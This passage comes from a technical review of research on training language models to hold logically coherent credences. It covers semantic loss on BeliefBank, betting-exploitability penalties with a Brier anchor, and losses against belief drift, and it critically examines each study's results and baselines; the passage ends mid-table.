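Ordinary training on about 804 random facts scored 0.97, slightly better than semantic training on the 796 premises and the rules. Ordinary training also had a slightly higher overall F1 when both methods used the same 10 or 75 per cent of the facts. Semantic training had a clear advantage only in the smallest sample, where its score of 0.81 was the same as the untrained model's.

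The rules are still useful when only the premises are labelled. Semantic training also avoids the time spent running a solver. The trained model answered all the questions in 2,405 seconds, while ConCoRD took 3,669. Training took 2,124 seconds, so the total time, including training, would be lower than ConCoRD's after two runs of the full set.

### The labels inside the loss

In the workshop version, Calanzone and colleagues point out that the semantic loss for a plain implication can harm accuracy because it doesn't depend on whether the premise is true. So they add the premise's known truth value to the constraint. The later paper calls the resulting constraint factual implication.

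If the premise is known to be true, only one combination of truth values remains, with both statements true. The loss becomes

−log(P(A) × P(B)) = −log P(A) − log P(B).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for two facts labelled "true". With credences of 0.9 for "bird" and 0.2 for "animal", the loss is 1.71, compared with 1.27 for the implication alone. This loss avoids implication bias because training now raises both credences.

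If the premise is known to be false, the loss is −log(1 − P(A)), the cross-entropy for a premise labelled "false", and the conclusion receives no gradient.

Factual implication is therefore the same as ordinary training on the premises and on every conclusion that follows from a true premise. Calanzone and colleagues describe the loss for a true premise as a special kind of cross-entropy. A fact that appears in many rules counts many times, which changes the balance between true and false examples.

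The comparison between 0.96 and 0.03 is therefore between two sets of labels, one with the premises and one that also has the conclusions the rules derive from them. Asai and Hajishirzi used rules in the same way to generate new labelled questions. The comparison shows that rules can turn a few known facts into many useful labels. It doesn't show that removing contradictions makes a model more accurate, because training on the same derived labels written out by hand would teach the same facts.

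Generalisation to new subjects has a similar explanation. The training and test subjects share many properties, so a model that learns that an albatross is an animal and not a virus can apply both lessons to a sparrow. Calanzone and colleagues also suggest that the similarity between training and test facts made the results possible.

### Three constraints on Llama 2

A second set of experiments separates the constraints more clearly. The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, on three constraints:

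- Negation: exactly one of A and "not A" is true.
- Factual implication: the premise has its known truth value, and it implies the conclusion.
- Combined: factual implication, together with the negation rule for both the premise and the conclusion.

Of the three constraints, only the negation constraint uses no truth values from the dataset. The combined constraint again reduces mostly to labels. When the premise A is true, the constraint is satisfied only if A and B are true and their negations are false, so the loss is the cross-entropy for four labelled statements. When A is false, A and "not A" have labels, and the only requirement based on coherence alone is that exactly one of B and "not B" be true.

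The table gives scores on the test subjects, averaged over four pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no". Negation self-consistency is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Factual accuracy (F1) | Implication self-consistency | Negation self-consistency | Perplexity |
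|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 52.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 52.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 44.90 |
| 7B, ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.85 |
| 7B, negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.21 |
| 7B, factual implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.15 |
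| 7B, combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.23 |

The factual-implication model has the highest factual accuracy and almost no negation self-consistency. It gave nearly every statement and its negation the same answer, so it would typically answer "yes" to both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Its training data contained no negated statements, and it seems to have learned the facts without learning to use the word "not". If it had answered "yes" to everything, its F1 score would have been much lower, because most facts in the dataset are false.

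The F1 score did not reflect this problem because it covered only statements without a negation. A model that answers those correctly but gives the same answers to their negations is wrong about the negations, and here a coherence test revealed those errors. Training had raised factual accuracy from 0.27 to 0.98 but reduced negation self-consistency from 0.34 to 0.01.

Under the training settings used, adding the negation rules raised negation self-consistency to 0.82 but lowered factual accuracy from 0.98 to 0.75, even though every true set of answers satisfies those rules. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, and a longer training run might have reduced the trade-off.

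The ordinary Llama training run is a weak baseline. Its factual accuracy was 0.21, lower than the untrained model's. It scored 0.14 on the BeliefBank training subjects, even though it had learned from their facts. Macaw scored 0.97 on the same subjects after ordinary training on 75 per cent of the facts. The Llama run evidently failed to fit its training labels, so beating it is little evidence for semantic loss.

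Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency, but perplexity rose by 19 to 28 per cent with semantic training. This was much less than the increase with ordinary training.

### What negation training did without labels

The negation-only model is the best test of coherence training in this paper, because its loss contains no facts. Scores differ widely between answer words, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table gives factual accuracy, then negation self-consistency.

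| Answer words | Untrained | Negation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.91 |
| Yes, no | 0.37, 0.43 | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.83 |
| Correct, incorrect | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Right, wrong | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.78 |

Training used two pairs of answer words, most likely the first two in the table. With those words, negation self-consistency rose to 0.92 and 1.00, but factual accuracy improved by only 0.03 and 0.07. The pair with perfect self-consistency had a factual accuracy of 0.44, lower than the untrained model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt.

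With the other two pairs, the model's factual accuracy was zero, and it no longer gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The coherence it had learned therefore depended on the readout used in training. The combined model depended on it much less, with factual accuracy between 0.73 and 0.80 for all four pairs.

The paper's text reports that negation training improved factual accuracy by 19 per cent, but its table of averages shows a fall from 0.27 to 0.22, a decrease of about 19 per cent.

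The researchers also report scores for reverse implication, the rule that if B is false, A must be false too. These scores are hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, penalizes the model for accepting "not A", which the rule requires. A model that rejects every statement would get a perfect score, and the negation-only model did score 1.00 with both pairs of words for which its factual accuracy was zero. The paper's overall average includes two of these scores, so it isn't a reliable way to rank the models.

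### EntailmentBank

Calanzone and colleagues then tested the Llama models, without further training, on EntailmentBank, a collection of short proofs about science. In one proof, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" together imply "the ice undergoes a phase change". That conclusion can be a premise in the next step. A model violates a step if it accepts all the premises and rejects the conclusion. The test included 302 proofs with 805 steps, and the scores cover proofs up to five steps deep.

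The factual-implication model scored 0.98 at every depth, averaged over two pairs of answer words. The untrained model's score fell from 0.87 at depth one to 0.63 at depth five. This looks like evidence that the factual-implication model had learned to follow implications in general.

However, the researchers labelled every statement in these proofs as true. A model that always says "yes" never accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, so it would score 1.00 without doing any reasoning. The answer counts in the appendix suggest that this explains much of the result. The table shows the counts and scores when the answer words were "yes" and "no".

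| Model | "Yes" | "No" | Neither | Score at depth 1 | Score at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Negation | 2,538 | 0 | 97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Factual implication | 2,557 | 0 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Combined | 2,079 | 486 | 70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The factual-implication model never answered "no", and neither did the negation-only model, which wasn't trained on implications. Both scored 0.99. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that follows implications from one that accepts every statement.

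This doesn't prove that the factual-implication model was merely agreeing. All the statements were true, so "yes" was always the right answer. The same model could reject false statements in BeliefBank. It also scored high when the answer words were "true" and "false", and in that format it called 194 of the 2,635 statements false. A fair test would add false statements to the proofs, or replace some premises with false ones, and check whether the model still accepted everything.

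The negation-only model gave no negative answers to plain statements, so its high score doesn't reflect an ability to tell true from false. When the answer words were "true" and "false", it gave neither answer to 1,695 statements, and its score dropped to between 0.03 and 0.05.

The researchers recommend the combined model when it is unclear which constraints an application needs. In the "true" and "false" format, it labelled 1,756 of the 2,635 true statements (67 per cent) as false, compared with 1,742 for the untrained model. Training on facts and rules about animals and plants therefore did not improve its answers about science in this format. Averaged across the two formats, its implication score was lower than the untrained model's at depths one and two, and higher from depth three onwards.

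### Other data, newer models and later work

Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on broad categories would transfer what it learned to narrower ones. They trained Llama 2 7B with the combined constraint on properties of six categories, including dogs, mammals and boats. The training data included labels for these parent categories, and false properties to prevent the model from accepting everything. They then asked the model about 432 subcategories, using facts that each shares with its parent category. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and negation self-consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.42. The gain shows that a model can apply learned facts to related subjects, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the rules.

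The same paper includes a run on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Combined training raised factual accuracy on BeliefBank from 0.45 to 0.73 and negation self-consistency from 0.42 to 0.80, close to the results for Llama 2. The paper lists a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after training. Changing the weights would probably change the perplexity at least slightly, so the second value may be a copy of the first rather than a new measurement.

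Some later literature overstates these results. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites Calanzone and colleagues to support the claim that logically consistent models "can be directly verified for correctness without requiring complicated benchmarks". The negation-only model is a counterexample. When answering "yes" or "no", it satisfied its constraint on every BeliefBank test pair, yet its factual accuracy, which had to be measured against labelled facts, was 0.44.

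*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested semantic loss on 18 prediction tasks with labeled training data, such as solving Sudoku grids. Language models wrote the rules as logical formulas, but the predictors were neural networks for these tasks, so the results bear only indirectly on a language model's beliefs. Before the penalty was added, less than 70% of the networks' outputs obeyed the rules on seven of the tasks.

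When the generated formulas matched the correct ones, adding semantic loss changed the average F1 score by 0.00 to 0.02, depending on which language model had written them. The gains came mainly from the most constrained tasks. On Sudoku, where only 11 per cent of outputs had obeyed the rules, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The paper suggests that ordinary training on labels already lowers the probability of many forbidden combinations, leaving the penalty less to correct. Sudoku rules also narrow the right answer far more than "a bird is an animal" does, since a few known digits can determine many others.

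## Training against guaranteed betting losses

Calanzone and colleagues put so many known facts into their loss that their results can't show what coherence adds. Dragonevskiy's experiments come closer to showing this, because his penalty contains no facts and he varied the factual labels separately. The penalty is the profit a bettor can guarantee when the model's credences set the odds.

All of these experiments come from a single-author preprint of September 2026, which no outside expert has reviewed. Dragonevskiy calls the experiments pre-registered, but he kept the criteria as dated files in his own project directory, so only his records show that he wrote them before each run. He released the files with the paper, so readers can compare the criteria with his verdicts, which include several failures.

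### Exploitability before training

For a statement and its negation, exploitability is half of |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|. For one statement asked in two formats, it is half the difference between the model's two credences. Both reach their maximum of 0.5 when the model is certain and contradicts itself.

Dragonevskiy first tested four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. He built 600 small groups of related statements, some about invented entities and some about real things such as capitals, mountains and rivers. The main groups covered negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). He asked about the statements in three formats: a Russian yes-or-no question, an English true-or-false question and a Russian question with numbered options. He took the credence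 from the first token of the answer.

He had decided in advance to end the project if the median exploitability was below 0.05 in every model, because that would be too little incoherence to matter. The first row of the table shows that every median was below 0.05. He added the breakdown in the other rows afterwards.

| Exploitability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
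| All main rules, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation in Russian, median | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Negation in English, median | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Russian against English, mean | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements above 0.25, Russian against English | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy accepted the verdict on the measure he had registered but continued the project. He wrote new criteria for training on negation and on agreement between formats, where the breakdown had shown more incoherence. This is a reasonable way to choose a target, but it means the training results concern types of incoherence he already knew were large.

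The pooled median is low because a model that answers "yes" to everything violates only one of the four main rules, negation. The smallest Qwen model's median for Russian negation was 0.472, close to the maximum, so the model typically gave a statement and its negation credences that were both near 0 or both near 1.

An exploitability above 0.25 between formats means the two credences differ by more than 0.5, so one is a "yes" and the other a "no". The smallest model therefore reversed its answer on at least a quarter of the statements. Dragonevskiy links this to his theorem about imitating authors who disagree, though he grants that matching a pattern to the theorem afterwards does not test it. The two formats differ in language as well as in answer words, so a model with poor Russian would show the same mismatch.

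He measured even higher exploitability, between 0.345 and 0.500, for statements of the form "if A, then B". He set these results aside because people don't use "if" the way the logical rule requires.

Three faults in the readout almost spoiled the measurements:

- One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and he discarded the whole first run.
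- One model's chat template opened in reasoning mode, which used up the token that should have held the answer.
- Answers to the numbered-option questions hardly correlated with answers in the other two formats, and an irrelevant sentence before the question could reverse them.

Dragonevskiy's filter removed questions on which the valid answer tokens received less than half the probability. It caught none of these faults, because a model can put nearly all its probability on valid tokens that don't mean what the experimenter thinks. He found the faults by comparing credences across formats. A penalty computed from any one of these readouts would have trained the model on wrong numbers without any visible error.

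### Training without an anchor

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The control runs used only a task loss, the cross-entropy on real-world claims known to be true or false. The penalty runs used the same batches and added to this loss the exploitability of negation pairs and of cross-format pairs, with a weight of 1.

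He repeated each kind of run four times with different random seeds. The table gives results on statements that didn't appear in training but came from the same templates as the training statements. Each ± is the standard deviation across runs. Each chained question states a series of comparisons and asks for another that follows from them.

| Measure | Untrained | Control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
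| Negation exploitability, median | 0.237 | 0.331 ± 0.053 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Cross-format exploitability, mean | 0.099 | 0.094 ± 0.036 | 0.043 ± 0.016 |
| Conjunction exploitability, mean | 0.070 | 0.118 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.026 |
| Fact accuracy | 0.553 | 0.862 ± 0.019 | 0.789 ± 0.052 |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 0.720 | 0.950 ± 0.028 | 0.704 ± 0.205 |

The control runs became far more accurate without becoming more coherent. The penalty runs nearly eliminated negation exploitability, a reduction much larger than the variation between runs. The cross-format improvement did not meet its criterion because the ranges of the two arms overlapped slightly.

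The penalty runs also failed the requirement not to lose accuracy. Their average deficit of 0.073 on facts is about two and a half times its standard error, not quite enough to rule out chance with four runs per arm. A more serious problem, hidden by the averages, is that the runs ended with very different results.

In one run, Dragonevskiy got the result he had hoped for. Negation exploitability was 0.006, and accuracy was about the same as the control's, at 0.855 on facts and 0.975 on chained questions. Two other runs were just as coherent but answered the chained questions no better than chance. When he probed the failures, he found two forms of collapse. In one, every credence was 0.5. In the other, credences were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. The formulas allow both of these degenerate solutions, and gradient descent reached them here in an actual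 language model.

Someone who tested these models only on coherence and facts could have missed this damage. The mean and spread imply that no penalty run fell much below 0.7 on facts, well above the untrained model's 0.553. The task loss trained factual answers directly, which partly protected them, but it didn't protect the ability to draw a conclusion from premises in the prompt.

### Adding the anchor

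In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier anchor, a loss term of 0.5 × (p − t)² for each real-world statement in the betting pairs. Here p is the credence, and t is the label, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A negated statement received the opposite label. Statements about invented entities received no label, because the honest credence for them is about 0.5.

He ran ten seeds with a penalty weight of 0.3 and ten control seeds. Later he trained a third arm with the anchor but no penalty, on the same data and seeds. The table includes all three arms.

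| Measure | Control | Anchor only | Anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation exploitability, median | 0.282 ± 0.097 | 0.118 ± 0.078 | 0.0015 ± 0.0028 |
| Cross-format exploitability, mean | 0.116 ± 0.030 | 0.137 ± 0.025 | 0.041 ± 0.012 |
| Fact accuracy | 0.832 ± 0.030 | | 0.848 ± 0.031 |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 0.940 ± 0.028 | | 0.914 ± 0.093 |

With the anchor and the penalty together, the model met every criterion. Both coherence improvements over the control were many times larger than their standard errors. Eight of the ten runs were stable, the number Dragonevskiy required. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one scored 0.840 on chained questions, just below the required 0.85.

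The accuracy differences are within the noise. The gain of 0.016 on facts is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the loss of 0.026 on chained questions is slightly smaller than its own. The data support only the claim that the model became coherent without a measurable loss of accuracy, though Dragonevskiy describes the fact result as an improvement over the control.

Even a reliable gain in accuracy over the control could have come from either the penalty or the additional labels that the anchor gave the penalty runs. Comparing accuracy with the anchor-only runs would separate the two, but the ablation reports only coherence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the penalty itself makes a model more or less accurate when both arms have the same labels.

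It is also uncertain how much of the stability came from the anchor, because the second experiment also lowered the penalty weight and added a selection step. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored the model on validation data by adding its error rate on facts to its two exploitabilities, and he kept the best checkpoint. Four further runs with the anchor and the original weight of 1 averaged 0.951 on chained questions, so the lower weight isn't needed. But selection might explain some of the stability, since it could have discarded checkpoints that had lost accuracy, and no run used the penalty and selection without the anchor.

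The comparison rests on only 14 runs. Two of the four runs without the anchor failed, as did two of the ten with it. If both set-ups had the same failure rate, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in the anchor's favour about 31 per cent of the time. The theory gives a good reason to expect an anchor to prevent collapse, and the result fits the theory, but these runs alone don't establish that the anchor prevents collapse.

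Coherence did extend to transitivity, a rule that the penalty didn't cover. Mean exploitability on transitivity was 0.0036 in the untrained model, 0.020 ± 0.005 in the control and 0.0015 ± 0.0014 with the anchor and penalty. All of these values are small. The anchor and penalty mainly prevented the harm that ordinary fine-tuning did to transitivity. The improvement over the untrained model was larger than the noise, but only about 0.002 per unit staked.

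### What the anchor does without the penalty

In the anchor-only runs, the anchor reduced the median on negation from 0.282 to 0.118. Adding the penalty reduced it to 0.0015. Dragonevskiy first credited the whole reduction to the penalty and corrected this after the ablation. Between formats, the anchor made no detectable difference, and only the penalty brought the two credences closer together.

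A likely reason is that the anchor trains each answer separately. It labels a statement and its negation with opposite truth values, so the model gets practice in treating "not" correctly. But unlike the penalty, the anchor doesn't require the model to give the same answer in Russian and English on new statements whose truth it doesn't know.

A larger experiment by other researchers had a similar result. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast news events by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score rewarded correct answers and a good Brier score on each question, with no term for coherence. As the forecasts improved, violations on a set of consistency checks also fell by 15 per cent overall, from 0.031 to 0.026. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75 per cent, but those of the negation rule, the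 simplest one, rose by 46 per cent, from 0.043 to 0.063.

Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, compared a betting penalty with Brier training. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, lowers the model's reward when a bettor could exploit its credences, using four types of rule. They report that it produced more coherent credences than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on the kinds of data used in training and on others. They conclude that training against violations works better than fitting labels for correct answers. This conclusion is about coherence, which their method optimises and Brier training does not, so it does not show which model was more accurate.

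Andrews and Sarkar also suggest using the guaranteed profit as a reward for a whole group of answers. They expect this reward, which a linear program would compute exactly, to be less noisy than one estimated by another model.

### An adversary that has to find the bets

The experiments above used information about which statements were negations or translations of each other. Free text doesn't come with that information, so Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network that placed the bets. He trained the network to maximise its guaranteed profit while training the language model to reduce that profit.

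The network divided a fixed budget among four genuine pairs and four decoys. A decoy might combine a statement with the negation of an unrelated one, and no bet on such a pair can guarantee a profit. The network received the credences and surface features such as negation words and overlap in wording, but no labels marking the genuine pairs. Over four runs, the share of the budget it bet on genuine pairs rose from about 50 to 75 per cent.

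The language model ended up about as coherent as with the exact calculation. Its negation exploitability was 0.000, its cross-format exploitability was 0.041 and its fact accuracy was 0.836. All three results met the criteria Dragonevskiy had set.

He hadn't set one for chained questions, where accuracy was 0.735 ± 0.102. He describes this as noisier, but the average is also much lower. It is almost the same as the untrained model's 0.730 and about 0.2 below the control from the previous experiment. That gap is more than three times its standard error. The learned adversary preserved the trained facts but seems to have prevented the reasoning gains of ordinary fine-tuning.

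The decoys were also fairly easy to recognise. Unrelated statements tend to share fewer words, so the adversary could identify many decoys from word overlap alone. In an essay or a conversation, the adversary would have to notice that two differently worded sentences make the same claim, and Dragonevskiy hasn't tested that.

### A second model family

Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different developer, using six runs per arm. Cross-format exploitability fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Fact accuracy was 0.822 with the anchor and penalty and 0.776 in the control. Five of the six runs were stable. The accuracy gain is larger than for Qwen, but the penalty runs again had labels that the control lacked.

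Median negation exploitability fell from 0.086 to less than 0.0001, while the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, each pair has an exploitability close to 0 or close to 0.5, so the median drops to about zero once more than half of the pairs are consistent. If all the remaining violations were full contradictions, a mean of 0.076 would correspond to contradictions in about 15 per cent of pairs. The negation results for Qwen are all medians, so Qwen may have similar remaining violations that these results don't show.

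Dragonevskiy also used the new models to test whether the training had taught negation in general or only a particular phrase. In training, negated statements began with the Russian for "it is not the case that". When the test used "it is false that" instead, the trained Phi models' exploitability rose from less than 0.0001 to 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control, so most of the effect carried over to the new wording. He couldn't run this test on the Qwen models with both terms because he no longer had their weights.

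### Failures at seven billion parameters

With the same settings, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's negation exploitability again fell to zero, from 0.118 ± 0.100 to 0.000. Its cross-format exploitability fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the required 2. The model failed both the accuracy and stability criteria. Fact accuracy collapsed to 0.513 in one of the four runs, and another run narrowly missed the stability limit. The remaining two runs scored between 0.789 and 0.829 on facts and almost perfectly on chained questions.

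The control is harder to interpret here than for the smaller model, because in two of its four runs the selection rule kept the model as it was before fine-tuning. It did so because ordinary fine-tuning had reduced coherence by more than it had raised accuracy.

Dragonevskiy later tried a lower penalty weight of 0.15 and a higher anchor weight of 0.8, with two runs of each. All four runs were healthy, with fact accuracy between 0.76 and 0.80. He concludes that larger models need new settings, not a new method. He may be right, but if one run in four collapsed regardless of the settings, four healthy runs in a row would still happen about 32 per cent of the time. He acknowledges that two runs per setting can't support a quantitative claim.

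### Low exploitability and extreme confidence

Low exploitability can mean that a model has sensible, consistent credences, or that it is certain of everything and happens to avoid contradiction. To distinguish these, Dragonevskiy returned to his first measurements and calculated the informativeness of each credence p as

1 − H(p) / H(0.5),

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The result is 0 for a credence of 0.5, 0.53 for 0.9 and 0.92 for 0.99.

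The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose median exploitability was 0.0001, had informativeness close to 1 almost everywhere. Even its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the rule. This means roughly nine in ten credences were above 0.95 or below 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter model was similar, while the smallest one was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

Two other results suggest that much of this certainty was unjustified. SmolLM3's informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher for real things than for invented ones, as it should be, but the larger Qwen models were certain about nearly everything.

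The second result is that the near-zero median for the whole data set hid large differences between subjects. When the negation and paraphrase pairs were split by subject, the 7-billion-parameter model's median exploitability was 0.000 on capitals, 0.428 on the heights of mountains and 0.482 on the lengths of rivers. A value near 0.5 is possible only if the model is almost certain of two answers that can't both be right, so in most river pairs at least one of the two confident answers was wrong.

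Dragonevskiy concludes that the larger Qwen models look more coherent partly because they are more confident. He suspects the cause is Qwen's post-training, the stage after initial text prediction, because SmolLM3 doesn't show the pattern. Only one model came from outside the Qwen family, so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of the developer's methods.

Matta and colleagues provide independent evidence, using answers labelled as right or wrong. In another Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, the two readouts that clustered near 1 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 56 and 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Repeated sampling, which had looked less coherent, did so about 83 per cent of the time.

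Models can also look coherent by committing to too little. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested four small models on 204 logic problems, asking whether the premises imply a statement and whether they imply its negation. It counted a violation only when a model's credences in the two implications summed to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, but its credences summed to only 0.115 on average. It answered "no" to almost everything and withheld a verdict on 93.8 per cent of the statements that followed from the premises.

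Their one-sided rule is correct for that question, because premises can leave a statement undecided. When the question is whether a statement is true, the two credences must sum to exactly 1, and the same numbers would give an average exploitability of at least 0.44. Dragonevskiy's method would therefore penalise this behaviour, but a penalty that copied the one-sided rule would reward it.

### Correcting the answers without training

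Dragonevskiy also tested whether the training was necessary. He took the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's credences for 206 pairs of real-world statements and moved each pair of credences to the nearest coherent values.

On negation pairs, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 0.527 to 0.612. A low starting accuracy is expected if the model often gives a statement and its negation the same answer, because exactly one of the two answers is then right. After the correction, the two answers are always opposite, and the initially more confident one is kept. That answer was right about 61 per cent of the time.

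On paraphrase pairs, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, from 0.500 to 0.468. This is consistent with the accuracy-dominance theorem, which covers only squared error. Averaging the two credences can turn a correct but uncertain answer into a wrong one when the model is confidently wrong on the other version. If half of the pairs were paraphrases, the drop would be a net loss of about seven answers out of 206, which could easily be chance.

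Dragonevskiy compares these results with the trained model's fact accuracy of 0.848 and concludes that the correction is no substitute for training. But unlike the corrected model, the trained model had learned from labelled facts. The control model reached 0.832 without any penalty, so most of the difference appears even without it. A fairer test would apply the same correction to the control model's answers.

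## Training beliefs to agree over time and across ways of reasoning

The penalties described so far compare a model's credences in different statements, or in one statement phrased in different ways. A model can also give inconsistent answers to the same question. Its credence may shift as it writes more text, without any new information, or its quick answer may differ from the one it reaches by reasoning. Several proposals from 2026 train models to remove these inconsistencies. Each proposal needs a rule for which of the two answers should change, and this choice largely determines whether the model becomes more accurate.

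### Beliefs that drift

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question twice in one text, so it can see its first answer when it gives the second. It starts with a probability of 0.60 for "yes". The table shows two ways the first answer might affect the second.

| | P("yes") after "yes" | P("yes") after "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60 |
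| Drift | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.64 |

The first row has the martingale property because the probability can change after each answer, but its expected change is zero. In the second row, the model's probability for "yes" rises by 0.04 on average, and this rise is predictable before the model writes anything. The model's own answers add no information about the world, so they give no reason for such a rise.

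In symbols, let θₙ be the model's distribution over its next answer after it has given n answers. The martingale property is

E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ for all n and k.

Equivalently, given the answers so far, every future answer has the same distribution as the next one.

Drift doesn't always mean incoherence. A model that writes one token at a time defines a single probability distribution over whole texts, and that distribution can give "yes" a probability of 0.60 in the first position and 0.64 in the second. The two numbers conflict only if both are credences in the same statement. In that case they break the rule of total probability, because 0.60 is not the weighted average of 0.70 and 0.55.

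Like the other coherence rules, the property doesn't require true beliefs. A model whose probabilities never change has no drift, even if it is wrong.

### A loss for drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes found in 2024 that language models violate the martingale property on synthetic tasks such as generating random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same violation in multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of every option directly. They prompted the model to write a list of 100 answer letters, drawn from its own probabilities.

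On a commonsense question, the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers drew five answers by asking the model the question in the ordinary way, then put these "seed answers" into the prompt.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent true belief but needs a few answers to reach it. They turn this idea into a loss that trains early predictions to match later ones:

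1. The model sees a question and a list of n answers, which may be empty, and samples several continuations of the list.
2. Averaging its predictions over these continuations gives an estimate of the distribution of the answer k steps ahead.
3. The procedure picks a short horizon k₁ from 1 to 5 and a longer horizon k₂ of at most 6.
4. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ p₍ₖ₂₎(a) log p₍ₖ₁₎(a), summed over the options a. Training treats the long-horizon prediction p₍ₖ₂₎ as a constant.

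In the drifting example, the short-horizon probability of "yes" is 0.60 and the long-horizon one is 0.64. The loss is 0.657, and its derivative with respect to the short-horizon probability is −0.17, so gradient descent raises that probability towards 0.64.

Even when the two predictions agree at 0.64, the loss is 0.653, because cross-entropy includes the uncertainty of the target. Holding the target fixed matters because training could otherwise lower the loss to zero by making both predictions certain. Fixing the target removes that direct incentive, but both predictions come from the same weights, so an update to one also moves the other.

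The loss is differentiable except for the sampling of letters in the continuations. To account for this, the researchers sometimes add a small reinforcement learning correction with a weight of 0.01.

### What the theorems assume

Kim and colleagues prove that a low loss limits drift. Their first theorem covers a single question and has three assumptions:

- The procedure samples enough continuations for its estimates to converge to the model's actual predictions at every horizon.
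- After training, the predictions for any two horizons have a KL divergence of at most ε, whatever answers the model has already given. KL divergence is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum.
- The loss has a positive chance of selecting every pair of horizons.

Under these assumptions, the drift in the probability of any set of answers is at most √(ε/2). The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions' probabilities can differ given the KL divergence between them. In the example, the divergence is 0.0034, which gives a limit of 0.041, just above the actual drift of 0.040.

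The theorem relies almost entirely on its second assumption, that training has already made the predictions agree. It then translates this agreement from one measure into another. The paper itself calls the result a conditional guarantee. The third assumption doesn't hold in the experiments, since the loss never extends more than six steps ahead. The paper responds that the instability occurs only at the beginning.

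A second theorem extends the result to new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. It assumes that the loss on new questions exceeds the training loss by at most a known amount. The average drift is then at most a multiple of the square root of the sum of the training loss and that amount. This bound is informative only if "loss" means the KL divergence alone. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 has no drift, but its cross-entropy is 0.67. Using 0.67 as the loss, with the horizon probabilities used in training, gives a bound of about 5.8, but the average drift can't exceed 2 anyway.

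### Less drift, similar accuracy

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on questions from CommonsenseQA. They used only 20 groups of answer lists for Llama and 12 for OLMo, with each group built from one question. Drift fell substantially in both models, and it also fell on two benchmarks outside the training data, AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Combining training with seed answers reduced drift the most.

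The table gives accuracy in per cent on TinyMMLU, AI2-ARC and CommonsenseQA, in that order.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
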